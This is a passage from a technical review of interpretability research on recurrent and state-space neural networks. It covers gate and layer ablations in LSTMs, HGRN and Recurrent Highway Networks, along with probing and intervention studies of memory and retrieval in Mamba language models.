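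On boards much larger than those used in training, the plan faded before it could connect a box to its target. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas before it failed above 15 by 15. As a rough illustration, if a plan keeps 80% of its strength at each square, 11% remains after ten squares. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the signal grows at each square. Taufeeque and colleagues saw unstable activity and a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4 on one 40 by 40 level, although they report in their main text that 1.4 solves a level of that size.

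An automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 box and agent movement channels in each of four other networks trained from different random starting weights, compared with 38 in the original. All four had channels for both near and distant moves, and had similar weights for extending paths. Most also had the pattern of weights that makes competing directions suppress one another. This replication did not repeat the memory ablations or the writing experiments, so the evidence that these channels influence behaviour comes only from the original network. The automatic labels for box and agent channels were also imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual labels (F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true channels found).

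### When a single unit is enough

Training can make single units meaningful. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained plain networks with 20 units on simple symbol-processing tasks. They added noise to each unit in proportion to its previous activity and penalized large weights. Noise has little effect on a tanh unit close to −1 or 1, where the slope is almost zero, and a unit that stays at 0 receives none. After training, most units were silent and the others behaved almost like switches.

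One network added pairs of numbers in base 4, digit by digit. It used only six units, and only unit 14 had substantial weights back into the recurrent layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández therefore suggest that unit 14 stores the carry, the only information that the task requires from one digit to the next. They did not ablate unit 14, but the weights are strong evidence, because if no other unit feeds back into the recurrent layer, any information kept between digits must pass through unit 14.

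Single units thus describe a network well when training favours a few active units, or when a threshold or gate makes one unit act as a switch. The kick neurons fit the second case, as do the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found. A direction describes the network better when many units each add a little to a running total, as in the sentiment networks. If a direction has equal weights on 650 units, each unit accounts for 0.15% of its squared length, so removing one would usually have little effect even if the whole direction were essential.

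## Removing gates and layers before and after training

Removing a gate changes how every unit in a layer writes, keeps or reads out information. Researchers do this in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. They either train a new network without the gate, to test whether the architecture needs it to learn the task, or disable the gate in a trained network, to test whether that network uses it.

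A single memory cell is enough to show the difference. The cell below keeps a running average of its input, with a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1:

```
original:                     c(t) = 0.9 c(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)
forget gate forced to 1:      c(t) = c(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)
retrained without the gate:   c(t) = c(t−1) + 0.1 ( x(t) − c(t−1) )
```

If x stays at 1, the original cell settles at 1. With the forget gate forced to 1, the cell reaches 10 after 100 steps and keeps growing, which ruins the network. But a network trained without the gate can learn to subtract the cell's old value from the new content, as in the third line, which is identical to the first when multiplied out. An LSTM can do roughly the same, because its candidate receives the previous hidden state. Disabling the gate after training would therefore make it look essential, even though retraining the network without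 it would make it look redundant.

Conversely, a gate might help a network learn and then settle at a constant value. Fixing it at that value after training would then change nothing.

### Eight LSTM variants trained from scratch

*LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) is the largest retraining study. Its baseline was an LSTM with peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly. The study compared this baseline with eight variants, each with a single change. Three variants each fixed a different gate at 1. One removed the tanh that produces the candidate, and another removed the tanh applied to the cell state before readout. One coupled the input and forget gates, so that f = 1 − i. One removed the peepholes, and the last fed the previous values of all three gates into every gate.

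They trained all nine networks on three tasks: labelling each frame of recorded speech with one of 61 sounds, turning pen movements into characters, and predicting the next step of Bach chorales. For each network and task, they ran 200 training runs with randomly chosen layer size, learning rate, momentum and input noise, for a total of 5,400 runs. From each set of 200, they took the 20 runs that did best on validation data and compared their average test performance with the baseline's.

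| Change to the LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No tanh on the cell state | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No input gate | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| No output gate | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| No tanh on the candidate | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| Gates also receive previous gate values | No significant change | No significant change | Worse |
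| Coupled input and forget gates | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| No peepholes | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The forget gate was the only gate whose removal hurt performance on every task. Coupling it to the input gate did no significant harm. The coupled network erases old content in proportion to the new content it writes. This suggests that the LSTM needed some way to discard old content but did not need a separate gate to do it.

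The tanh on the cell state mattered just as consistently, and the two results may be related. When the forget gate is fixed at 1, a cell shrinks only if new content has the opposite sign. If each frame adds 0.1, the cell reaches 3 after 30 frames, and the average speech recording has 304. At 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so further changes to the cell barely affect the hidden state. Greff and colleagues suggest that the tanh stops large cell values from destabilizing the rest of the network, and that the GRU can do without it because coupled gates keep its state bounded. On that account, the forget gate helps partly by keeping the cell within a usable range.

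Tuning each variant separately makes this study's comparison unusually fair, since a variant could compensate for a lost gate with a larger layer or a different learning rate. But a statistically significant difference can be small, so the case for the forget gate depends on how consistently removing it hurt performance. The lack of a significant effect on music also doesn't prove that the other gates are useless there, because the test may have missed small effects.

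### One gate that both erases and writes

Greff and colleagues removed gates one at a time. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, removed two of them and trained the resulting network, which they call JANET, from scratch:

```
f(t) = σ( W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f )
h(t) = f(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + ( 1 − f(t) ) ⊙ tanh( W_c x(t) + U_c h(t−1) + b_c )
```

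The model has no output gate and no tanh on the cell state, so the cell state and the hidden state are the same vector. Greff and colleagues had found that removing this tanh hurt performance, but in this model the coupled gate keeps every unit between −1 and 1. A modified version subtracts 1 from the argument of the sigmoid that controls writing, so it lets in slightly more than it erases. Every unit still stays below about 2.7 in absolute value.

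JANET classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy when reading them one pixel at a time, compared with 98.5% for a standard LSTM. With the pixels in scrambled order, JANET scored 92.5% and the LSTM scored 91%.

The network also needed suitable starting values. LSTMs usually start with a forget-gate bias of 1, which puts the gate at about 0.73. The digit images contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels, and a cell with that gate value keeps only 4% of its content after ten of them. The researchers instead used chrono initialization, which draws the starting biases from a range chosen to match the delays in the task:

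```
b_f = log( u ),   with u drawn uniformly from 1 to T_max − 1
```

T_max is the longest delay the network should handle. For a 784-pixel image, the slowest cells start with a gate of about 0.9987 and keep 97% of their content over 20 blank pixels. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby call this initialization paramount for getting such networks to work on a wide range of data. The experiment therefore shows that one gate can be enough if it is initialized well, but other LSTMs might do worse after losing two gates.

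The name "forget gate" is also a little misleading here, because the same number controls both how much the network erases and how much it writes, as the update gate does in a GRU. JANET's success is evidence that these tasks didn't require an output gate or a second, independent gate, but it doesn't show that erasing matters more than writing.

### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Newer recurrent language models make it possible to separate forgetting itself from control over when to forget. Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, introduced HGRN, whose state update is linear in the previous state. Leaving out a fixed rotation of its complex-valued state, each layer computes:

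```
h(t) = λ(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + ( 1 − λ(t) ) ⊙ c(t)
λ(t) = γ + ( 1 − γ ) ⊙ μ(t)
```

The gate μ(t) and the new content c(t) depend only on the current input. The vector γ is a learned lower bound on how much the state keeps, and it increases from the bottom layer to the top.

Qin and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured perplexity (lower is better). They used two baselines, so only figures that share a baseline are comparable. Their set-up implies that they trained every variant from scratch, though they don't say so outright. For example, they report that some networks without the lower bound failed to converge.

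| Baseline | Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, trained on the Pile | None | 4.14 |
| | λ fixed at its lower bound | 4.84 |
| | No forget gate | 57.42 |
| 46 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103 | None | 24.14 |
| | No lower bound | 24.71 |
| | No input gate (without the factor 1 − λ) | 25.03 |
| | No output gate | 25.50 |
| | λ fixed at its lower bound | 27.70 |

Removing the forget gate from the larger model multiplied its perplexity by almost 14. Fixing λ at its lower bound, so that each unit forgets at its own constant rate whatever the input, raised perplexity by only 17%. Most of the forget gate's benefit in this network therefore comes from letting old content decay at all, and a smaller part comes from adjusting the rate to the input.

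The figure of 57.42 probably reflects more than a loss of forgetting. Setting λ to 1 would make the factor 1 − λ equal 0, so nothing new could enter the state, and setting λ to 0 would leave the layer with no memory. Removing the forget gate must therefore have either changed how the network writes to its state or erased its memory. HGRN also can't use the workaround from the running-average example within a layer, because its new content doesn't depend on the previous state.

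The smaller model gives the fairer ranking because all three gates are compared with the same baseline. In that model, fixing the forget gate raised perplexity by 15%, while removing the input gate raised it by 4% and removing the output gate by 6%. Greff and colleagues had guessed that language modelling would resemble music, where removing the LSTM's input or output gate did no significant harm. The small increases from removing either gate in HGRN fit that guess reasonably well, although the two architectures differ in many ways.

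Keeping more of the past is not enough by itself. Qin and colleagues compared HGRN without its lower bound to LRU, a linear recurrent network with fixed decay rates. LRU kept more at each step, with average rates of 0.75 to 0.79 across its layers, compared with 0.52 to 0.63. Yet its perplexity was 29.86, against 24.71 for HGRN without the bound. (The networks differ in other respects too, so the gates may not account for the whole gap.)

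The lower bound made little difference to language modelling but was much more important on the Long Range Arena, a set of long-input tasks. With it, HGRN scored 92.92% on Pathfinder and 97.50% on Path-X, two tasks that involve tracing paths through images. Qin and colleagues report no score on either for the version without it. On the text task, HGRN scored 88.14% with the lower bound and 87.79% without it.

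### Two tasks on which networks did better without a forget gate

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, measured how well an LSTM's state predicts readers' brain images, rather than how well the LSTM performs its task. They trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict the next word of a *Harry Potter* novel, leaving out one chapter. They ran it on that chapter, which eight people had read in a brain scanner, and fitted a linear map from the LSTM's state to the brain images. The score was the cosine similarity between predicted and actual images, rescaled so that 0.5 means no similarity and 1 means a perfect match in direction.

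In the gate experiment, the researchers trained new models with one gate fixed at 1. The score fell sharply without the output gate but seemed to improve without the forget gate. They suggest that a single chapter may not be long enough to require forgetting, and that reading involves combining information from the whole text. They attribute the drop without the output gate to disrupted training, because that gate is closest to the hidden state and receives the error signal first. They did not test these explanations separately.

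Another of their results makes the forget-gate finding less surprising. Averaging the vectors of all the words read so far gave a score of 0.817, close to the LSTM's best score of 0.862. A slowly changing summary of the text therefore predicts the scans well. An LSTM cell with its forget gate fixed at 1 adds new content to everything it has already stored, so its memory is closer to such a summary. The scanner also recorded only one image for every four words, so rapid changes in memory do little to improve the score. A gate that helps predict the next word could easily make this score worse.

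The second exception comes from video. Fanta, Shao and Ma (2021), in *"Forget" the Forget Gate*, trained a network with six LSTM layers to reconstruct ordinary street scenes, then looked for events that it reconstructed badly, such as a car on a footpath. They also trained versions without the forget gate and versions without the input gate. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on three sets of videos, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect detection.

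| Network | Avenue | Ped1 | Ped2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 65.2 | 65.2 | 75.6 |
| Without the input gate | 65.8 | 66.1 | 85.5 |
| Without the forget gate | 67.6 | 69.7 | 87.0 |

Fanta and colleagues argue that a forget gate discards earlier frames that the network needs. But each input contained only four frames, so a cell without a forget gate had little to accumulate. Removing the input gate also raised the score on Ped2 by 9.9 points, compared with 11.4 for removing the forget gate, so the gain there isn't specific to forgetting. The standard network may simply have been hard to train on this task.

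Other changes make the comparison harder to interpret. The network without a forget gate also used a sigmoid in place of the tanh that produces the candidate. Its printed cell equation leaves out the input gate as well:

```
as printed:               C(t) = C(t−1) + candidate
with the input gate:      C(t) = C(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ candidate
```

This may be a misprint, but if it matches the code, the network lacked two gates instead of one. Fanta and colleagues also tested the model from every training epoch and reported the best result, which tends to inflate scores and can favour whichever network's scores vary most between epochs. Their study is weak evidence against the forget gate in general, but it does suggest that networks may not need one for very short inputs.

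### Disabling gates in a trained Sokoban network

All of these studies compared separately trained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues instead altered the trained Sokoban network whose path channels store its plan, without retraining it. The network makes three passes before each move, and during the first they replaced one gate or state with its average value in all three layers.

| Replaced with its average | Drop in levels solved |
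|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state | 21.28% |
| Input gate | 100% |
| Candidate | 100% |
| Output gate | 100% |
| Hidden state | 100% |

The forget gate, which had mattered most consistently to Greff and colleagues' LSTMs, was the least important component here.

Taufeeque and colleagues explain this by where the network keeps its memory. When the forget gate and the old cell state are both replaced with their averages, their product becomes a constant μ, and the update reduces to:

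```
c(t) ≈ μ + i(t) ⊙ g(t)
h(t) ≈ o(t) ⊙ tanh( μ + i(t) ⊙ g(t) )
```

Nothing specific to the current game passes directly from the old cell to the new one. But the network computes i, g and o partly from the previous hidden state, so the plan can still reach the new state through them. The network mostly rewrites its plan at each pass instead of leaving it in the cell.

Such a memory can last even with a forget gate of 0. Suppose a single unit has an input gate fixed at 0.9, and its previous hidden state feeds both the candidate and the output gate with a weight of 3:

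```
g = o = tanh( 3 × 0.68 ) ≈ 0.97
c = 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.87
h = 0.97 × tanh( 0.87 ) ≈ 0.68
```

The hidden state reproduces itself at every step, although the cell keeps nothing from one step to the next. Disabling the candidate or the output gate would therefore destroy this memory, while disabling the forget gate would have no effect. By contrast, in the number units that Lakretz and colleagues studied, closing the forget gate mid-sentence would erase the record of whether the subject is singular or plural.

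The output gate in this network is also unusual because it uses a tanh instead of a sigmoid, so it can reverse the sign of what it multiplies. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the negative values that mark blocked paths to this gate. Replacing it with its average therefore deletes information about the board as well as removing control over the readout. The same is true of the candidate, which the paper counts as a gate. Of the three gates in the table with a 100% loss on the paper's count, only the input gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1, like the forget gate.

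The 2.66% result means only that changes in the forget gate's value mattered little during the first pass. It doesn't mean the network could cope with a gate stuck at 0 or 1, because a gate fixed at its average still lets old values decay at a constant rate, much like HGRN with its λ fixed. The cell state can matter more than the gate that controls it because fixing the gate still lets stored values through, while fixing the cell state deletes them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that information in the cell state is not relevant to solving most levels, but a loss of about a fifth is too large to ignore.

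The gate also kept working normally during the second and third passes. The researchers found that it matters in one place, the four channels that pick out the next action at the agent's square, where an open forget gate lets evidence for the next move build up in the cell. Those channels become strongly active on the second pass, so an ablation limited to the first pass may miss part of the gate's contribution.

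The four losses of 100% cannot be ranked because every level was lost in each case. Ablating fewer channels at a time, or moving each value only partway toward its average, might reveal differences between them.

### Removing a layer from inside the recurrent loop

Researchers can run the same two experiments on layers. Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, put several layers inside the update of a single hidden state instead of giving each layer its own, so the state passes through all of them at every time step:

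```
s_0 = h(t−1)
s_k = T_k ⊙ H_k + ( 1 − T_k ) ⊙ s_(k−1)      for k = 1, 2, …, 6
h(t) = s_6
```

Layer k computes new content H_k, and the gate T_k determines how much of it replaces the incoming state. If T_k is 0, the layer passes that state through unchanged. Layer 1 computes its gate and new content from the current input x(t) and the previous hidden state, while each later layer uses only the output of the layer before it.

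Zilly and colleagues disabled one layer at a time in a trained six-layer network that predicted Bach chorales. They gave the layer's gate a large negative bias, which pushed T_k toward 0, and measured the loss on the training data without retraining the network. Disabling any layer generally raised the loss substantially, and disabling the first layer raised it far more than disabling any other.

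The first layer leads partly because it is the only layer that receives x(t), so disabling it also cuts the network off from the music. The network would then make the same predictions for every chorale if it started from the same hidden state. The experiment therefore cannot separate the importance of the first layer's computation from the importance of having an input. Separating them would require sending x(t) to another layer when disabling the first, or training a network in which every layer receives x(t).

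This layer's gate was also typically the most open in the recordings, so the layer that changed the state most had the greatest influence. The missing input affects only the measurement of influence, but one would expect an open gate in the layer that has to bring in new information.

Recurrence adds a second difficulty. Disabling a layer in a feedforward stack changes the signal once, before it reaches the later layers, but in a recurrent loop the altered state passes through the stack again at the next time step with the same layer missing. The chorales average 61 steps, so disabling one of six layers removes 61 of the 366 layer computations on the longest path through a piece of average length.

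Suppose that the missing layer makes the state shrink by an extra 5% at each step, and nothing corrects the error. After one step, the state is at 95% of its intended value, but after 61 steps it is at only about 4%. A layer that contributes little at each step can therefore seem to contribute a great deal over the whole sequence.

Errors from removing a layer don't have to keep building up. If any earlier deviation shrinks by half at every step, a constant error of 0.05 added per step levels off at 0.1. The damage therefore depends on how long errors persist in the recurrent loop as well as on what the layer computes. Disabling the layer at a single time step and tracking the loss afterwards would help separate these two effects.

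Hermans and Schrauwen avoided this problem in their network by removing only a layer's direct contribution to the output, which left the recurrent loop intact.

Zilly and colleagues also trained networks of different depths from scratch to predict words in the Penn Treebank. They kept the total number of parameters fixed, so the hidden state shrank from 1,275 units with one layer to 830 with ten. Perplexity still improved as they added layers. A network with fewer layers can therefore learn the task, though less well, whereas the chorale network generally got much worse when any one of its layers was disabled. The later layers in a trained loop are fitted to the output of the earlier ones, and they are not retrained when a layer is disabled.

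Greater depth improved perplexity in both series of models that the researchers compared, with and without shared word vectors. But the paper's abstract probably overstates the effect, because it attributes an improvement from 90.6 to 65.4 to depth alone, with the same number of parameters. The model that scored 65.4 also shared word vectors between input and output, had a lower weight penalty, and had 23 million parameters instead of 32 million.

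### Whether one gate matters most

No gate is the most important in every network, but for networks trained from scratch, the evidence is strongest for the forget gate. Removing it hurt LSTMs on all three of Greff and colleagues' tasks, and holding it fixed hurt the smaller HGRN model more than removing either of the other gates. The exceptions from brain images and video weaken this evidence only a little, because the brain-image task favors a slowly changing summary and the video inputs are only four frames long.

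However, the claim is about the ability to discard old content, which a network can do without a separate forget gate. A coupled gate was enough in the LSTM and in JANET, and a fixed decay rate provided most of the benefit in HGRN. The output gate has no consistent rank. JANET did well without one and HGRN lost little, but Qian and colleagues' score fell most when they removed it.

These retraining studies are a poor guide to which gate an already trained network depends on. The Sokoban network had a forget gate throughout training and still learned to carry its plan mainly through the hidden state. Its designers could not have predicted from the studies that averaging the forget gate would reduce the network's performance by 2.66%, while averaging the input gate would eliminate it.

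## Layers, heads and recurrent state in state-space language models

The Sokoban network could do without a working forget gate because its other gates also receive the previous hidden state. Gates in Mamba and related language models don't receive the previous hidden state of their own layer, so any information a layer retains has to persist in its recurrent state. These models also have more kinds of component than an LSTM, and researchers have found large effects in different components.

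### The selective update

A Mamba layer first passes its input through a linear map, a short convolution over the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) and a nonlinear function. The result, u(t), has one number for each channel, and each channel d has its own state, a vector h_d of N numbers. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, set out the update. Leaving out the biases, it is:

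```
Δ(t) = softplus( S_Δ u(t) )       step size, always positive
B(t) = S_B u(t)                   write vector, N numbers
C(t) = S_C u(t)                   read vector, N numbers

h_d(t) = exp( Δ_d(t) A_d ) ⊙ h_d(t−1) + Δ_d(t) u_d(t) B(t)
y_d(t) = h_d(t) · C(t)
```

A_d contains negative numbers that stay fixed after training, so exp(ΔA) always lies between 0 and 1. The layer then multiplies each y_d by z_d(t), another number computed from the current input.

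| Mamba coefficient | Nearest part of an LSTM | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| exp(ΔA) | Forget gate | Does not depend on the previous hidden state |
| ΔB | Input gate | Writes with N weights, some of which may be negative |
| C | Output gate | Combines N stored numbers into one |
| z | Output gate | Can be greater than 1 |

In Mamba, the step size Δ controls both forgetting and writing. With A = −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and writes 0.01 times the new content, while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and writes three times the new content. In this respect Mamba is closer to a GRU or JANET than to an LSTM, whose input and forget gates can vary independently. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all channels in a head share one step size.

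### The stream between the layers

Layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output:

```
r_ℓ(t) = r_(ℓ−1)(t) + output of layer ℓ at token t
```

After the last layer, a linear map turns this vector into scores for the next token. Only the recurrent states and the short convolution carry information from one token to the next, not the stream. For an early word to affect a much later prediction, some layer must write it into a state and later read it back into the stream. Deleting all of the states or all of the stream would block this path, so a useful comparison must alter only parts of each.

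Researchers can remove a layer and let the residual stream carry everything else past it. They can also zero one head's output, replace its step size, or edit a state or the stream directly. These components differ greatly in size. In the Mamba-2 model used in *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), which has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token, while one layer's state has 1,048,576 (128 heads, each with 64 channels of 128 numbers).

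### How a state can store pairs

Koren and colleagues worked out what such a state could contain in a task called associative recall. The model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and, when it later reads "B", has to output "3". They removed the gating, the step size and the nonlinear functions from a one-layer Mamba and found weights that still solve the task:

```
h(t) = h(t−1) + u(t) B(t)ᵀ

u(t)  contains the previous token and the current one
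B(t)  is the address of the previous token
C(t)  is the address of the current token

recalled = Σ  value × ( address of its key · address of the query )
```

The convolution joins each token to the one before it, so the state stores "3" under the address of "B". When "B" appears again, its address becomes the read vector. If all the addresses are at right angles to each other, every term in the sum is zero except the one for "3".

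Giving every token its own dimension allows exact recall, but a real vocabulary would need far too many dimensions. Shorter addresses overlap a little. If the addresses of "A" and "B" have a dot product of 0.1, reading with "B" returns "3" plus a tenth of "6". With 16 facts there are 15 such errors. They would add up to 15 times the size of one error if they all pointed the same way, but many cancel, so the total is typically about 4 times the size of one. Koren and colleagues prove that recall succeeds with high probability if N × D, the state size times the embedding size, grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the memory needed, as does squaring the vocabulary size.

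They then trained models of many sizes on a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 16 facts. The simplified models' accuracy followed the predicted curve, and full Mamba models' accuracy did too after the researchers adjusted a constant. This is only moderate evidence for the circuit, because the researchers also prove that any method of storing pairs in a fixed memory needs at least this rate of growth. More specific evidence comes from using the model's own weights to translate a state back into the vocabulary. The raw state had no visible pattern, but the translated one closely matched the table of keys and values.

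The circuit gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Koren and colleagues point out that one can rotate the embedding and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the computation, as with the rotated two-unit memory described earlier. Ranking individual state coordinates could therefore miss a memory that is clear in the translation.

### Different states that look identical

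Wagh and Singh (2026) tried to use Mamba's state as a ready-made summary of a sentence in *Lost in State Space*. They took a model with 130 million parameters, averaged the 16 numbers in each channel's final state, and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement produced vectors whose first eight numbers were almost the same.

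A probe trained on these vectors to detect whether sentences are grammatical classified all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that are not. Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe could not learn because its input was nearly constant.

But a probe on the same kind of vector classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy, against 84.4% for the average of the layer outputs. Both figures come from a single training run. The states must differ in ways that a probe can use, so more than their shared component matters. Cosine similarity hides such differences when all the vectors share a large component. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

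In another method, Wagh and Singh read the layer output after the learned projection, at the end of every 32-token stretch. On a sentence-similarity test, these outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, higher than the 0.9992 for final states. Yet a probe trained on the outputs did not collapse on grammaticality, which also shows that high cosine similarity alone does not explain the collapse.

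The probe received only the average of each channel's state, and averaging may also have erased information that the model can read through C. In the recall circuit, a value v stored under the address (1, −1) is held as (v, −v), which averages to zero, but reading it with C = (1, −1) gives 2v.

Yarden and colleagues avoided both problems when they probed the states of their larger models. They kept every number in the state and standardized each one across examples, which removes the shared component. Their probes could recover which of 20 professions the text had paired with a given name. The tasks and models also differ, so this does not directly test the explanation. But correlating raw states in a context-swap experiment, as Chien and colleagues did for LSTM layers, could make it wrongly appear that such a layer ignores its context.

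### How far retrieval depends on a few heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the heads that find information in a prompt. They compared state-space models with transformers, whose attention heads take weighted averages of vectors from all earlier tokens rather than keeping a recurrent state.

Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which the model must output the letter of the right option. They describe two kinds of head. A gather head collects each option into the vector at that option's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer picks out the right option and moves it to the position where the model answers.

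In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, Bick and colleagues first removed all layers above the aggregate head and every other head in the two layers containing the gather and aggregate heads, so backups in those places could no longer help. Removing either the gather head or the aggregate head then lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39%. In the complete model, removing ten such heads lowered MMLU accuracy by only about six points.

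For the complete models, they selected heads by their effect on a separate task (looking up a word's number in a list) and then disabled more and more of them.

| Model | Type | MMLU, intact | Without 10 heads | Without 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Transformer | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.7% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 60.7% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Llamba-3B | Mamba-2 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
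| Zamba2-7B | Mamba-2 with some attention | 65.1% | 63.0% | 54.0% |

Llama-8B depends heavily on a small group of 30 heads, about 3% of its 1,024, but its knowledge score fell only from 68.5% to 64.4%. Llamba-8B lost very little on MMLU, and Bick and colleagues infer that its heads are individually weaker and back one another up. The smaller Llamba-3B fits this account less well, because it lost almost ten points when the first ten heads were removed and hardly any more after that.

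Llamba-8B depends on these heads more on other tests than on MMLU. Removing 30 of them raised its perplexity on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage, by 82%, compared with 115% for Llama-8B. Bick and colleagues write that the model keeps over 95% of its performance on retrieval tasks, but by their own figures it lost 9.5% on one of them, extracting facts from web pages.

To locate the difference between the two architectures more precisely, the researchers trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-8B. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. They then put back one original Llama layer at a time, without further training. Most replacements left the score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring just one attention head in that layer raised it to 44%, and restoring a second head as well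 produced the rest of the gain.

This shows where the Mamba-2 layers failed to copy the transformer, but not where a model trained as Mamba from the start would do its retrieval. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which wasn't trained to copy a transformer, gives some evidence of that. Bick and colleagues cut it down, keeping only four channels for the aggregate step, and it still scored 52% on MMLU, about 86% of the score they compared it with. But the cut-down network may depend on those channels more than the complete one does.

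In models that combine attention and state-space layers, the attention layers do the aggregation. In Zamba2-7B, disabling aggregation in nine attention heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The state-space layers were still working but could not make up for the loss.

### Changing how strongly a layer writes

Yarden and colleagues altered the step sizes rather than removing heads. Their models read a phonebook and have to give the number of one person, whom the prompt names before the phonebook begins. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, although limited memory should cause little trouble when the model in principle needs to store only one entry.

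In a second version, the word "target" stood directly before the right entry. This one word more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The researchers then ran both versions and copied the step sizes for the number's ten digits from one run into the other:

1. Copying from the marked version into the unmarked one raised accuracy to almost the level of the marked version.
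2. Copying in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked version.

Multiplying the same step sizes by a constant could also bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero. A second model, with 7.3 billion parameters, behaved similarly. These tests used 500 phonebooks for each model.

The researchers copied the step sizes of every head in every layer at ten tokens, which comes to 71,680 values per phonebook in the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows that step sizes matter, but not that a few heads are responsible.

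Enlarging the step size at a number's digits makes that number much stronger in the state than all the others, so the model might repeat the strongest number instead of matching it to the name. Copying values from the marked version is better evidence than scaling about normal operation, because the model produced those values itself.

The model must retain the number as well as write it strongly, since every later entry can erase some of it. Yarden and colleagues changed only the digits of the right entry, so in their models stronger writing was enough to make up for what later entries erased.

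To find out why the model's own step sizes were too small, they trained probes to tell the right entry from the others. In the marked version, the probes could do this from the token's vector in the residual stream within one or two layers. In the unmarked version this took nearly ten layers, because the model had to bring the name forward from the start of the prompt. The step sizes reflected the difference several layers after the residual stream did.

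The delay matters because the useful writing happens early. When the researchers copied step sizes into layer 1, then layers 1 and 2, and so on, most of the gain in accuracy came from adding the early and middle layers. In the first of these layers, the token's vector already identified the right entry, but the step sizes did not yet respond to it.

Copying the whole token vector, which also changes B and C, improved accuracy about as much as copying the step sizes alone. Copying the step sizes was therefore enough to produce most of the effect, though changing B and C separately might also have some effect.

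### Editing the state and the residual stream

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared recurrent states with the residual stream. They used a Jacobian lens, which averages, over 1,000 texts, the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to a recurrent state or an earlier point in the stream. Multiplying a state by this average Jacobian gives a vector that the model's output map can turn into words.

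One prompt for Mamba-2 was about which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands. The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, but Mamba-2 has to connect the landmark to its location. In layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during the words "its northern border" and reappeared at the end of the prompt.

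Over six kinds of task, Wang and Reid scored how highly each lens ranked such intermediate concepts. A score of 1 means always first, and 0 means never in the top 100. These are some of the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an unstated middle step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Arithmetic with several operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
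| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Rhymes in poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

Shuffling the state's coordinates before applying the lens lowered the first state score from 0.557 to 0.021, so the lens was not simply finding likely words in any large vector. The state did better than the stream on all six tasks in Mamba-2, and on four or five in the other three Mamba models.

That result is about decodability. To measure influence, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from the state in each of the middle 33 layers of Mamba-2. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The state as a whole must matter, since it carries almost all the information from earlier tokens. Either the removed directions weren't needed for these answers, or the same information was available elsewhere in the model.

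Removing ten chosen directions from the residual stream left 22 of 37 answers correct. As controls, the researchers removed single coordinates with similar variance, which left 22 or 26 correct. One very large coordinate had distorted the choice of directions. When the researchers excluded it from the lens and chose again, removing the new directions left only 12 answers correct.

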